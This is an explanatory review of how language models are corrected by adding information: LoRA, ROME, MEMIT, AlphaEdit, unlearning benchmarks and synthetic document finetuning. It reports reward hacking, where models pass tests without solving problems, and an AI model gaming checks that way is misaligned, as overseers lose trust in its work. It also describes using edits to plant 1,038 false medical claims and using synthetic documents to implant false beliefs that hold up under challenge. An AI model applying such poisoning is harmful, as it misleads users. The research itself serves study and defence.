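# Fixing Language Models by Adding Corrective Information Instead of Retraining Them or Removing Data

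## What it means to fix a model by adding information

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from enormous amounts of writing rather than from rules a programmer types in, and it also picks up falsehoods, dangerous information and bad habits. A developer who finds such a fault can train a new model on better data or try to remove the fault from the existing one. The third option, additive correction, is to leave the source of the fault in place and add something that overrides it, such as a corrected fact, a stack of documents or a separate component. Additive correction takes few resources and often works on the question that prompted it, but researchers disagree about how well it works beyond that question.

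In the Stanford HAI interview *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, contrasted language models with ordinary software. A programmer can find the faulty line in ordinary software and rewrite it, but a language model's developers don't know which of its billions of parameters to change when it makes a mistake.

### Weights, activations and the stages of training

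Those parameters are mostly weights. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, and a weight is the strength of a connection between two of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed. Activations are the values that the units produce while the model processes an input, and they change with every input. When people say that a model "knows" the capital of France, they mean that a question about France sets off activations that lead, through the weights, to the word "Paris".

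Developers train language models in stages. The makers of Olmo 3, an open model family led by the Allen Institute for AI, published their whole process. Pretraining came first and gave the model its general knowledge, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or word fragments (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A shorter stage then taught the model to handle long documents.

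"Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data than pretraining and usually more data than post-training. Most midtraining data looks like ordinary documents, but the Olmo team deliberately mixed in some instructions and worked reasoning, so the boundary with post-training is not sharp.

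Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It includes finetuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good outputs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the number used in pretraining.

Pretraining also accounts for most of the cost of building a model, which makes full retraining an unattractive remedy. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Roughly 47 of those days went on pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage (midtraining alone took a day and a half), and nine on post-training, where the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar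 split for another open model, with about 235,000 of some 250,000 chip-hours spent on pretraining and 4,000 on post-training. Both projects are modest compared with leading systems, which now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers keep those systems current through continued finetuning and outside databases instead.

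Paying to retrain a model doesn't guarantee a fix. A new model trained on the same data will probably learn the same fault, so the developer must first find the documents that caused it.

### Finetuning and low-rank adapters

Finetuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example yields a gradient, which specifies how to shift every weight to make the desired output more likely. This is an imprecise way to change a single fact. In the Stanford HAI interview, Mitchell used the example of the then-recent news that Rishi Sunak had become prime minister of the United Kingdom. A model changed too little gives his name only for one exact wording of the question, while a model changed too much names him as prime minister of India.

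Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper form of finetuning that leaves the original weights alone. A layer's weights form a large matrix W, a grid of numbers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company, writes the modified version as

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices, γ is a fixed scaling factor, and training changes only B and A. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, their product has the same shape as W, but the two together hold only about 131,000 numbers. The 16 is the adapter's rank. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, the original *LoRA* (2021) paper reported a 10,000-fold cut in the number of parameters to train.

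Training only BA and leaving W frozen loses little, at least at the scale of most corrections. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium datasets, and that in reinforcement learning even a rank of 1 was enough. LoRA falls behind when the dataset exceeds what the adapter can store, as in anything resembling pretraining. Because W never changes, one server can hold many adapters and switch between them. The developer, or anyone else who has the files, can also undo a correction by dropping the BA term, which restores the old model.

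### What counts as an addition

Corrections can't be classified as additive or subtractive by whether they add numbers to the weights or subtract them, because every change to a weight matrix W has the form W + Δ, where Δ contains both positive and negative numbers. This is true of teaching a model a new fact and of gradient ascent, an unlearning method that runs training in reverse to make certain answers less likely.

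An additive correction gives the model new information or a new component to override a fault, but leaves the source of the fault in place. A subtractive correction aims to remove the knowledge or behaviour without replacing it. Developers can attempt this by filtering the training data, removing a module, or unlearning, which means further training a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data.

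By this measure, much "unlearning" is addition. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that knowledge editing replaces a model's answer to a question with a new one. If the new answer is a sentence such as "I don't know", the same method produces a model that appears to have forgotten. The paper tested this on Llama-2-7B with 40 real-world facts and measured how far the model's answers still overlapped with the true ones. Gradient ascent wrecked the model, cutting the overlap to 0.00 on both the facts to forget and the facts to keep. AlphaEdit, an editing method that installed refusals, scored 0.08 on the facts to forget and 0.69 on the facts to keep. On facts that the model had learned only in recent finetuning, gradient ascent did better at preserving the facts to keep, scoring 0.69 to AlphaEdit's 0.25.

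A low overlap shows that the model has stopped giving the answer, but the model may still have the knowledge. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to treating suppression and removal as the same thing. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where the developer names an exact set of training data and the treated model must be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without it. Trained refusals, overwritten facts and output filters may all be useful, but Yoon, Jun and No argue that these methods solve different problems. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also distinguishes removal from suppression, and warns that confusing them misleads people about what the methods can do for legal compliance. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that strict removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters and is hard to guarantee,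 and presents suppression as the pragmatic alternative.

Corrections can be written into a model's weights or stored outside them, a choice Mitchell described in an early interview. His group's method MEND wrote new facts into the weights, which he compared to correcting a student's beliefs before sending the student out into the world. SERAC, from the same group, left the model unchanged and gave it the equivalent of a notebook of corrections to consult when a topic came up. Ten thousand notebook entries interfere with one another less than ten thousand changes to the same weights. Mitchell also thought the notebook approach was better for reasoning about what follows from a correction, though "far from perfect".

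### Three kinds of fault

The simplest kind of fault is a factual error. For example, when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, it lacked the information that Rishi Sunak was the British prime minister. There is a correct answer in this case, and the developer can supply it. Most of the old information can stay, since the model should still be able to name previous prime ministers.

True but dangerous knowledge requires nearly the opposite approach. If a model can give correct instructions for building a bomb, there is no better fact to replace them with, and anything left in the weights is a hazard because someone may extract it. The developer can add a refusal or resort to adversarial addition, which means deliberately adding false or misleading information to corrupt what the model knows. Deciding what to remove is also a policy question. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a ban on bomb-making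 help covers only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well.

A bad disposition is a tendency that runs through many answers. Mitchell mentioned a public dialogue model that was consistently negative about vaccines. One corrected sentence would not fix that. The developer wants a different attitude across conversations that nobody has written down in advance, so success is harder to check.

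A method can therefore work well on one of these faults and be useless on another. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people having different faults in mind.

### Five tests

The first few checks have standard names in knowledge editing research, and *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines them formally. The remaining checks matter more for safety.

1. Does the correction take? The model should give the new answer to the question that the developer corrected. Editors call this reliability.

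2. Does it reach rephrased and related questions? *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) has a neat example about the country where jazz began. A rephrased question asks in which country people created jazz. A related one asks in which country the genre played by the drummer Hamid Drake began, so the model has to combine the corrected fact with another.

3. Is it local? Unrelated answers should stay as they were. In the same example, the model should still say that Hamid Drake plays jazz.

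4. Does it withstand attempts to recover the old content? Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which supposedly forgotten material came back after a paraphrase, a question in another language or a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards). In others it took a little extra finetuning, or mere quantization, the routine practice of storing weights at lower precision to save memory.

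5. Does it last through later training? Nobody need be attacking the model here. Developers go on training it for their own reasons, and the correction has to survive that.

An edit that looks perfect when only the edited fact is checked can still fail the second test. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, trained a tiny model of 31 million parameters only on artificial facts, so that they could check every consequence of an edit. Some facts followed from others, in the pattern "Mary works at Acme; Acme is in Springfield; Mary lives in Springfield". Editing one person's employer succeeded every time, but the person's home town almost never changed to match. A real language model may do better, since this one seems never to have fully learned that the third fact follows from the other two, and it had stored many of the towns separately.

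On the fifth test, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that finetuning often weakens earlier knowledge edits, especially in smaller models, and sometimes makes the model give an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one.

A model can also keep expressing a correction without the correction having its intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, such as by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. Models that learn to cheat this way can become badly behaved in general. Hoping to limit this effect, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed that view, even under hostile questioning. But when they then let it learn to cheat, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on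 a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. This result comes from one model and a handful of runs, but a developer who had only checked whether the model endorsed the view and kept to it under hostile questioning would have expected the documents to reduce misbehaviour.

### Who defends what

Kevin Meng and colleagues developed ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite individual facts in a model's weights. They argue that researchers can locate where a model stores a fact and replace it by making a small, computed change (a rank-one change in ROME's case).

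Synthetic document finetuning instead trains the model on a large number of machine-written documents that all treat a claim as true. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Slocum and colleagues later argued that the resulting beliefs hold up under challenge and often resemble genuine knowledge inside the model. Jose and Stastny accept that the method can create new associations but doubt that it can reliably override old ones.

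Adding examples of well-behaved AI to a model's training data is meant to shape its dispositions. Supporters want many such examples, preferably added before post-training begins. Korbak and colleagues tested this in midtraining in 2026 and, according to Jose and Stastny, found that the effects often did not survive further post-training.

Mitchell's notebook, LoRA adapters and steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations while it runs, are all ways to make detachable corrections. They are attractive because they leave the original model intact and let the developer inspect, replace or withdraw each correction separately.

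The case for removing knowledge instead of adding corrections is strongest when the knowledge is dangerous. The WMDP paper, which introduces a set of test questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, uses unlearning to remove such knowledge from trained models. Some developers instead filter hazardous documents out of the data before training. Supporters of removal object that added information may only cover up the original knowledge, and that a determined user or simply the next round of training can uncover it again.

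## The case for rewriting single facts in the weights

Knowledge editors rely on the claim that some layers of a language model work like lookup tables, in which a subject's name retrieves the stored information about it. If that's right, a developer can correct one entry by finding it, computing a replacement and writing it into the weights, without retraining the model or writing thousands of documents. Editing is quick. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) timed 10,000 edits to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. ROME, the older editor, took 12.29 hours, or about four seconds per fact, and its successor, MEMIT, took 7.44 hours, or about three seconds per fact.

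### Finding where a fact sits

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Part of what it adds comes from attention, which copies information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. The MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector k, the key. The second, W, turns the key into a vector v = Wk, the value, which the layer adds to the hidden state. On the lookup-table view, k identifies the subject and v carries facts about it.

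Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this view with what they call causal tracing. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model usually stopped answering "Seattle". In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation at a time. If restoring an activation brought "Seattle" back, that activation was carrying the fact.

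In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention's. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts at the end of the name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

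This is decent evidence that the middle MLPs matter, but weaker evidence that each fact is stored in one location. The effect spreads over a range of layers, and Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. Tracing may also help locate the best layers for only one editing method. In the tiny models that Iofinova and Alistarh trained on artificial facts, it identified the layers where ROME worked best but missed the late layers where finetuning did the least damage.

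### The ROME update

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. Suppose a developer wants the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, and tracing has identified a layer.

ROME first finds the key, k. It runs the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random texts and averages k at the name's last token, so that the key doesn't depend on one context.

Next, with the weights frozen, it uses gradient descent to find the new value, a vector v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it. The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", because the model should still treat the Space Needle as a tower after the edit.

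The last step is to change W so that it returns v\* for the key k\*, while disturbing the existing entries as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value the layer gives now. C summarises which directions the layer's existing keys tend to use, and ROME estimates it once from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change away from the directions those keys use most. The change is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so it is a matrix of rank one. It has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, but ROME computes it from a formula instead of training it.

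### A worked example

A small layer shows what the formula does. Let keys and values have two numbers each, and let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W returns every key unchanged. Suppose the Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower has the key (0, 1), while the value (1, 0) means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris. The layer then maps each tower to the right city.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs the value (0, 1) for the key (1, 0). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator of Λ is 1. So the update is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0):

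Δ = [[−1, 0], [1, 0]]

W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The Space Needle's key now gives (0, 1), Paris. The Eiffel Tower's key gives (0, 1) as before.

Now take another Seattle tower with the key (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps heavily with the Space Needle's. The edit was meant only for the Space Needle, but it also changes this tower's value from (0.8, 0.6), which leans towards Seattle, to (0, 1.4), which has no Seattle component. The update shifts each key's value in proportion to that key's overlap with the edited one, here 0.8, and real subjects of the same kind are likely to have overlapping keys.

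Too little overlap can also be a problem, because an edit at (1, 0) doesn't change the output for a key at right angles to it. That protects the Eiffel Tower fact, but it can also leave unchanged some facts that ought to change. In a larger layer, the sentence "Seattle's most famous landmark is the Space Needle" would start from a key for Seattle. If that key has no overlap with the Space Needle's, the edit won't change the sentence. Meng and colleagues report that, in practice, ROME's edits work in only one direction, so a developer who wants to change both sentences has to make two edits.

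The edit is also exactly reversible. Subtracting Δ from W′ gives back the identity matrix, and a developer only has to save two short vectors to be able to do this. After further edits, removing an early one leaves behind its influence on the later ones, because ROME computes each edit from weights that already contain the previous edits.

### How well single edits work

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. Each comes with rephrased prompts and with prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still correct. When ROME edited GPT-2 XL with 7,500 of these statements, one edit at a time, the new answer was more probable than the old one every time on the original wording and 96.4% of the time on the paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was still more probable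 in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

Finetuning one layer also scored 100% on the original wording, but its score on neighbours fell to 40.4%. Finetuning with a cap on how far each weight could move scored 70.3% on neighbours but failed on half of the paraphrases. No other method in the comparison did well on both neighbours and paraphrases, which is the editors' best evidence that they have found something real about where facts are stored.

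After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. The edit carried over to sentences the model hadn't seen, but it also led the model to generate new falsehoods consistent with the changed fact. The model still gave another physicist, Robert Millikan, the same field as before, whereas two rival editing methods moved him into medicine too.

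The same operation can insert falsehoods just as easily. In *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) used it to put 1,038 false biomedical statements into GPT-J. The edits had a 99.7% success rate and did not change the model's score on a standard measure of general language ability.

### From one edit to thousands

ROME makes one edit at a time, and a developer may have thousands. MEMIT handles them as a batch. It stacks the new keys into a matrix K₁, stacks the gaps between wanted and current values into a matrix R, and solves for all of them together:

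Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, but with a weight that the developer sets to control how much the old entries count against the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that the two methods have the same goal and differ mainly in strictness. ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new entries, which lets it solve for a whole batch in one formula. In the two-number example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the Space Needle only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

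MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, because small changes to many weights do less harm than a big change to a few. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first computes what the hidden state after layer 8 should be for each new fact. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, since each edit alters the input to all the later layers.

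After using MEMIT to make 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 98.9% success on the original wording, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on prompts about neighbouring subjects, where the unedited model scores 83.5%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on each test, which is chance level because each test compares the probabilities the model gives to two answers. For a handful of edits, ROME did slightly better than MEMIT on paraphrases, probably because it enforces each edit more strictly.

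*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a guarantee that an edit will not change the layer's values for a sample of keys K₀, which represent knowledge the developer wants to protect. It constructs a projection matrix P that sends these keys to zero, then applies ΔP instead of Δ. Since PK₀ = 0, (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. The directions that P preserves are called the null space of the protected keys.

Protection has a price, and the example with the towers makes it visible. Suppose the developer protects the second Seattle tower, with the key (0.8, 0.6), and still insists on sending the Space Needle to Paris. The only change that does both gives

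W′ = [[0, 1.33], [1, −0.33]]

The edited layer now places the Space Needle in Paris and leaves the second tower where it was. But its output for the Eiffel Tower, which the developer didn't protect, has moved from (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33), which is roughly Seattle. Protecting the Eiffel Tower as well would leave no direction in which to make the edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have many more independent directions for edits, but still a finite number, and the guarantee covers only what the sample of protected keys represents.

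### Writing in "I don't know"

Three studies have compared dedicated unlearning methods with editing methods that replace the original answer with a refusal or another answer, and the results vary considerably with the model and the benchmark.

Gradient ascent suppressed the 40 real-world facts that Li and colleagues tested even more fully than AlphaEdit did, but it wrecked Llama-2-7B. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on facts to keep, is a fairer comparison. On Llama-2-7B, its overlap with the true answers was 0.30 on the facts to forget and 0.62 on the facts to keep, compared with 0.08 and 0.69 for AlphaEdit. Rephrasing the questions raised the overlap on the facts to forget to 0.42 for gradient difference and 0.14 for AlphaEdit. The ranking is less clear on Mistral-7B, where gradient difference scored 0 on the facts to forget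 and 0.52 on the facts to keep, and AlphaEdit scored 0.26 and 0.66. Editing also has a practical advantage, since it doesn't require a set of facts to keep.

ROME and MEMIT badly damaged Llama-2-7B in the same test, reducing the overlap to almost nothing on both sets of facts. Li and colleagues fixed this by joining five questions into one and giving the joint question a single refusal, so that 80 facts took only 16 edits. Both methods then scored close to AlphaEdit and slightly better than gradient difference. This works because all the questions can share the answer "I don't know", so it wouldn't help a developer with 80 different corrections to make.

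*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It uses TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors that lets researchers train a comparison model that has never seen the facts to be forgotten. TOFU's main measure is a statistical test of whether the treated model behaves differently from this comparison model, and a result above 0.05 counts as success. None of the unlearning methods passed. ROME passed narrowly, with 0.121, when the new answer was simply the word "dummy", but this means little because the score for the model's remaining abilities dropped to 0.153, against 0.614 for the comparison model. With more elaborate replacement answers, the model edited with ROME often produced no output.

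IKE, which puts examples of the corrected answer into the prompt, had the best balance in that study. With wrong answers as replacements, it scored 0.249 on forgetting and 0.473 on remaining abilities. But IKE doesn't change the weights, so anyone with access to the model itself can leave the examples out.

A privacy request may require removing everything a model knows about a person, which is harder than deleting a list of facts. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) argue that existing editors fail at this because they compute a separate change for each fact and the changes conflict. Their method, CAE, collects facts about the person from Wikidata, selects the most informative prompts (about 70 were enough), and penalises edits that differ from the average of the others. They tested it on RWKU, a benchmark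 of 100 entities including Jackie Chan, editing one entity at a time out of Llama 3 8B. The table gives the model's scores on questions about the target and about closely related facts that it should keep.

| Method | Target (lower is better) | Related facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 26.2 | 72.6 |
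| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 |

Negative preference optimisation is a dedicated unlearning method that trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers. CAE beat it here with nearly the same damage to related facts, and needed one 40-gigabyte processor, while full finetuning needed two 80-gigabyte ones. Plain MEMIT roughly matched CAE. On a subset of ten entities, however, a version of negative preference optimisation with adversarial training forgot slightly less than CAE but did much less damage to related facts. It scored 15.5 on the target and 63.4 on related facts, while CAE scored 12.9 and 53.5. On TOFU, CAE came second to a method that trains the model to prefer refusals.

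AlphaEdit's poor result is surprising, given its success in Li and colleagues' work. One possible reason is that the directions it protects include some that the facts about a famous person also depend on, so its guarantee also protects the facts it is meant to edit.

The examples in Han and colleagues also show that forgetting can take different forms. They asked edited models which nickname Jackie Chan got while working on building sites in Australia (the answer is "Jackie"). The model edited with CAE returned a reply that it couldn't find any information, while those edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit gave the wrong nicknames "The Smiling Assassin" and "The Bodyguard". Either kind of reply would count as forgetting, but a user would be better off with the refusal. After editing with CAE, the model still got 30% of multiple-choice questions about the targets right, down from 76%, and other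 researchers have recovered edited-out facts from models' hidden states.

### Editing conduct

DINM, a method from 2024, was an early attempt to extend editing beyond facts by using it to remove toxic responses. But in the lookup-table picture, the subject of a fact serves as the key, and a habit of being rude or dismissive has no subject. Meng and colleagues limit their claims to facts that link a subject to an object by some relation, and exclude spatial, mathematical and procedural knowledge. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements, using the last token of the phrase that describes the action as a stand-in for the subject. This can work for a verdict on one named action, but it gives no obvious way to change an attitude that shows up in conversations about anything.

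### Facts that depend on other facts

An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also lead the model to place it in France and to give the train as the quickest way there from London. Cohen and colleagues called such consequences ripple effects in 2023. Edits can fail to produce these effects, which remains the most serious objection to using them to correct what a model believes.

Iofinova and Alistarh used artificial facts, which allow exact measurement. In one dataset, knowing the first of two facts about a person was always enough to state the second. ROME changed the first fact every time and the second 90% of the time, leaving one person in ten with a contradictory record even under conditions about as favourable as one could design. When the second fact followed from the first only through a third, like the home town in the Acme example, it almost never changed.

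Defenders of editing can point to the limits of such tiny models. They can also reply that a developer can always add the consequences to the batch, since MEMIT has room for thousands of them. But someone has to list them all, and a correction is supposed to be appealing because the model works out the rest. Newer editing methods haven't obviously solved this. AlphaEdit did poorly when Slocum and colleagues tested belief depth, which is how far a model uses an implanted claim in related reasoning and stands by it when challenged.

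### Lenient tests

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) argues that lenient tests have inflated the scores of editing methods. CounterFact's main measure is lenient because it counts an edit as a success if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, even if it would generate something else. In the test with 10,000 edits, finetuning scored 99.4% on this measure, but the model's text had become so repetitive that Meng and colleagues describe it as complete generation failure. An older benchmark, zsRE, checks for side effects by asking about a random unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues admit that this check barely detects damage, which mostly affects neighbouring subjects.

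For this reason, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also measures fluency and consistency, and reports a test in which 15 volunteers compared texts from edited models. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the capped finetuning's when judging which was more consistent with the new fact. They also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic measures had missed.

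### Collapse under repeated edits

In the worked example, one edit unintentionally changed the location the model gave for another tower. A second edit would change other locations and could disturb the first edit, because ROME's C describes the keys of ordinary text and gives no special protection to earlier corrections. These errors add up, and in the MEMIT paper's comparison, ROME's scores on GPT-J were already falling at 32 edits.

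Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made successive edits to GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT. With both methods, scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily as edits accumulated, and the model eventually broke down. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT, and a single bad edit was more likely to destabilise the model. However, MEMIT's edits succeeded slightly less often.

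CAE shows a similar weakness. Han and colleagues edited five people out of one model in turn, and they correctly stress that the first ones stayed forgotten. But in their results, the model's score on the fourth person had already fallen from 0.85 to 0.26 after three edits, before they had edited that person. This would be a serious problem for a developer who receives a few deletion requests a week.

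The best reply is to avoid long sequences of edits. A developer can keep a copy of the unedited weights and reapply the whole list of corrections as one batch whenever the list grows. MEMIT made 10,000 edits this way, though performance on neighbouring facts fell by about ten percentage points. The approach works only until the developer trains the underlying model again, because training changes the weights and the keys and values must then be recomputed.

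## The case for teaching new facts with synthetic documents

When a developer edits a single fact, the model often fails to work out the consequences, so the developer has to list them too. The argument for synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is that a single sentence is a poor way to teach those consequences. A model learns that cakes bake at 350°F from recipes, oven manuals, cookery columns and disagreements between bakers, each of which uses the fact differently. To use a new fact just as widely, the model should learn it the same way, from thousands of varied documents that assume it is true.

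Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). Slocum, Minder and colleagues then refined it in *Believe It or Not* (2025) and compared it with prompting and with AlphaEdit. Their experiments mostly implant falsehoods, such as a baking temperature of 450°F. This makes the test clean, because the model is unlikely to have learned the falsehood elsewhere. It also means that most of the evidence comes from replacing truths with errors, which is the reverse of correction.

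### Writing the documents

The pipeline starts with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add olive oil, vinegar and a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter. The extra detail makes the claim easier to believe. It also settles questions that the claim leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law, so that the documents don't contradict one another.

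A language model then writes the documents in stages. It lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It generates specific ideas for each type, writes full drafts from them, then criticises and revises the drafts. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, one round of revision strengthened the implanted belief, while a second had no effect or slightly weakened it.

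Each fact required 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens. Generating these 20 million tokens cost about $80 with Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano, not including training. This is much less expensive than retraining, though far more expensive than a MEMIT edit.

The developer then trains a finished chat model on these documents with a LoRA adapter, using the pretraining objective and no user or assistant turns.

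A model trained on the synthetic documents alone learns to bring up their subject everywhere, because every text it sees is about that subject. For example, a model taught that the drug Relyvrio had excellent results in trials might mention it to someone asking about careers in healthcare policy. To prevent this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document.

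The model can learn to associate the implanted subject with the tag, which makes it less likely to bring the subject up elsewhere. Training also masks the tag, meaning it ignores the model's predictions of the tag itself, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. Removing the web pages made the model mention the subject more often, and training on the tag instead of masking it weakened the belief on some tests. With both the tag and the web pages, the models still brought up the implanted subject somewhat more than the original model did.

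### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by comparing an implanted fact with facts the model learned in pretraining. They test whether the model uses the implanted fact in related tasks and reasoning (generality), maintains it under scrutiny (robustness), and represents it internally the way it represents the pretraining facts.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and sorted the facts by plausibility. Nine were obviously false, including the cake claim and the inverse cube law. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Five were false accounts of events from before the model's training data ended, such as Kansas voters passing an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, which they actually rejected. The last five described invented events after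 that date, such as a failed uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024, so the model had no data to contradict them.

The researchers gave both prompting and AlphaEdit a reasonable chance to work. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) for each fact, and kept the best one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and turned each into an edit, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

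### Using the fact

The tests of generality check for the fact indirectly. For the cake claim, one task was to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. Another question was about safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries, and a third called for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget estimate takes several steps, because the model has to work out for itself that hotter ovens wear out sooner.

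SDF and prompting both passed these tests for most facts, though less often on practical tasks involving the obviously false ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Its models learned one part or consequence of a claim without connecting it to the rest. Models trained with SDF on English documents alone gave the implanted answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

This comparison is arguably unfair to editing methods, which are built for facts with a subject and an object. A story about a referendum doesn't have that form. If an edit leaves out the context, the model can't tell which amendment passed by 52% to 48%, but if the edit includes it, the activations that AlphaEdit uses as a key become muddled. Generating more rewrites of each claim didn't help. The result counts against using editing for complicated corrections, but it doesn't show that editing fails on the simple replacements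 it was designed for.

### Standing up to scrutiny

Prompting was less effective than SDF once the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told it that recent finetuning had taught it something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed. The prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit both answered that voters had defeated it.

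In a second test, models had to find the error in a passage containing the implanted claim. Given a passage about Kansas, the SDF model raised a minor objection about the resulting abortion ban but did not flag the invented vote. In a third test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. SDF models often argued back with details from the universe context, while prompted models often conceded.

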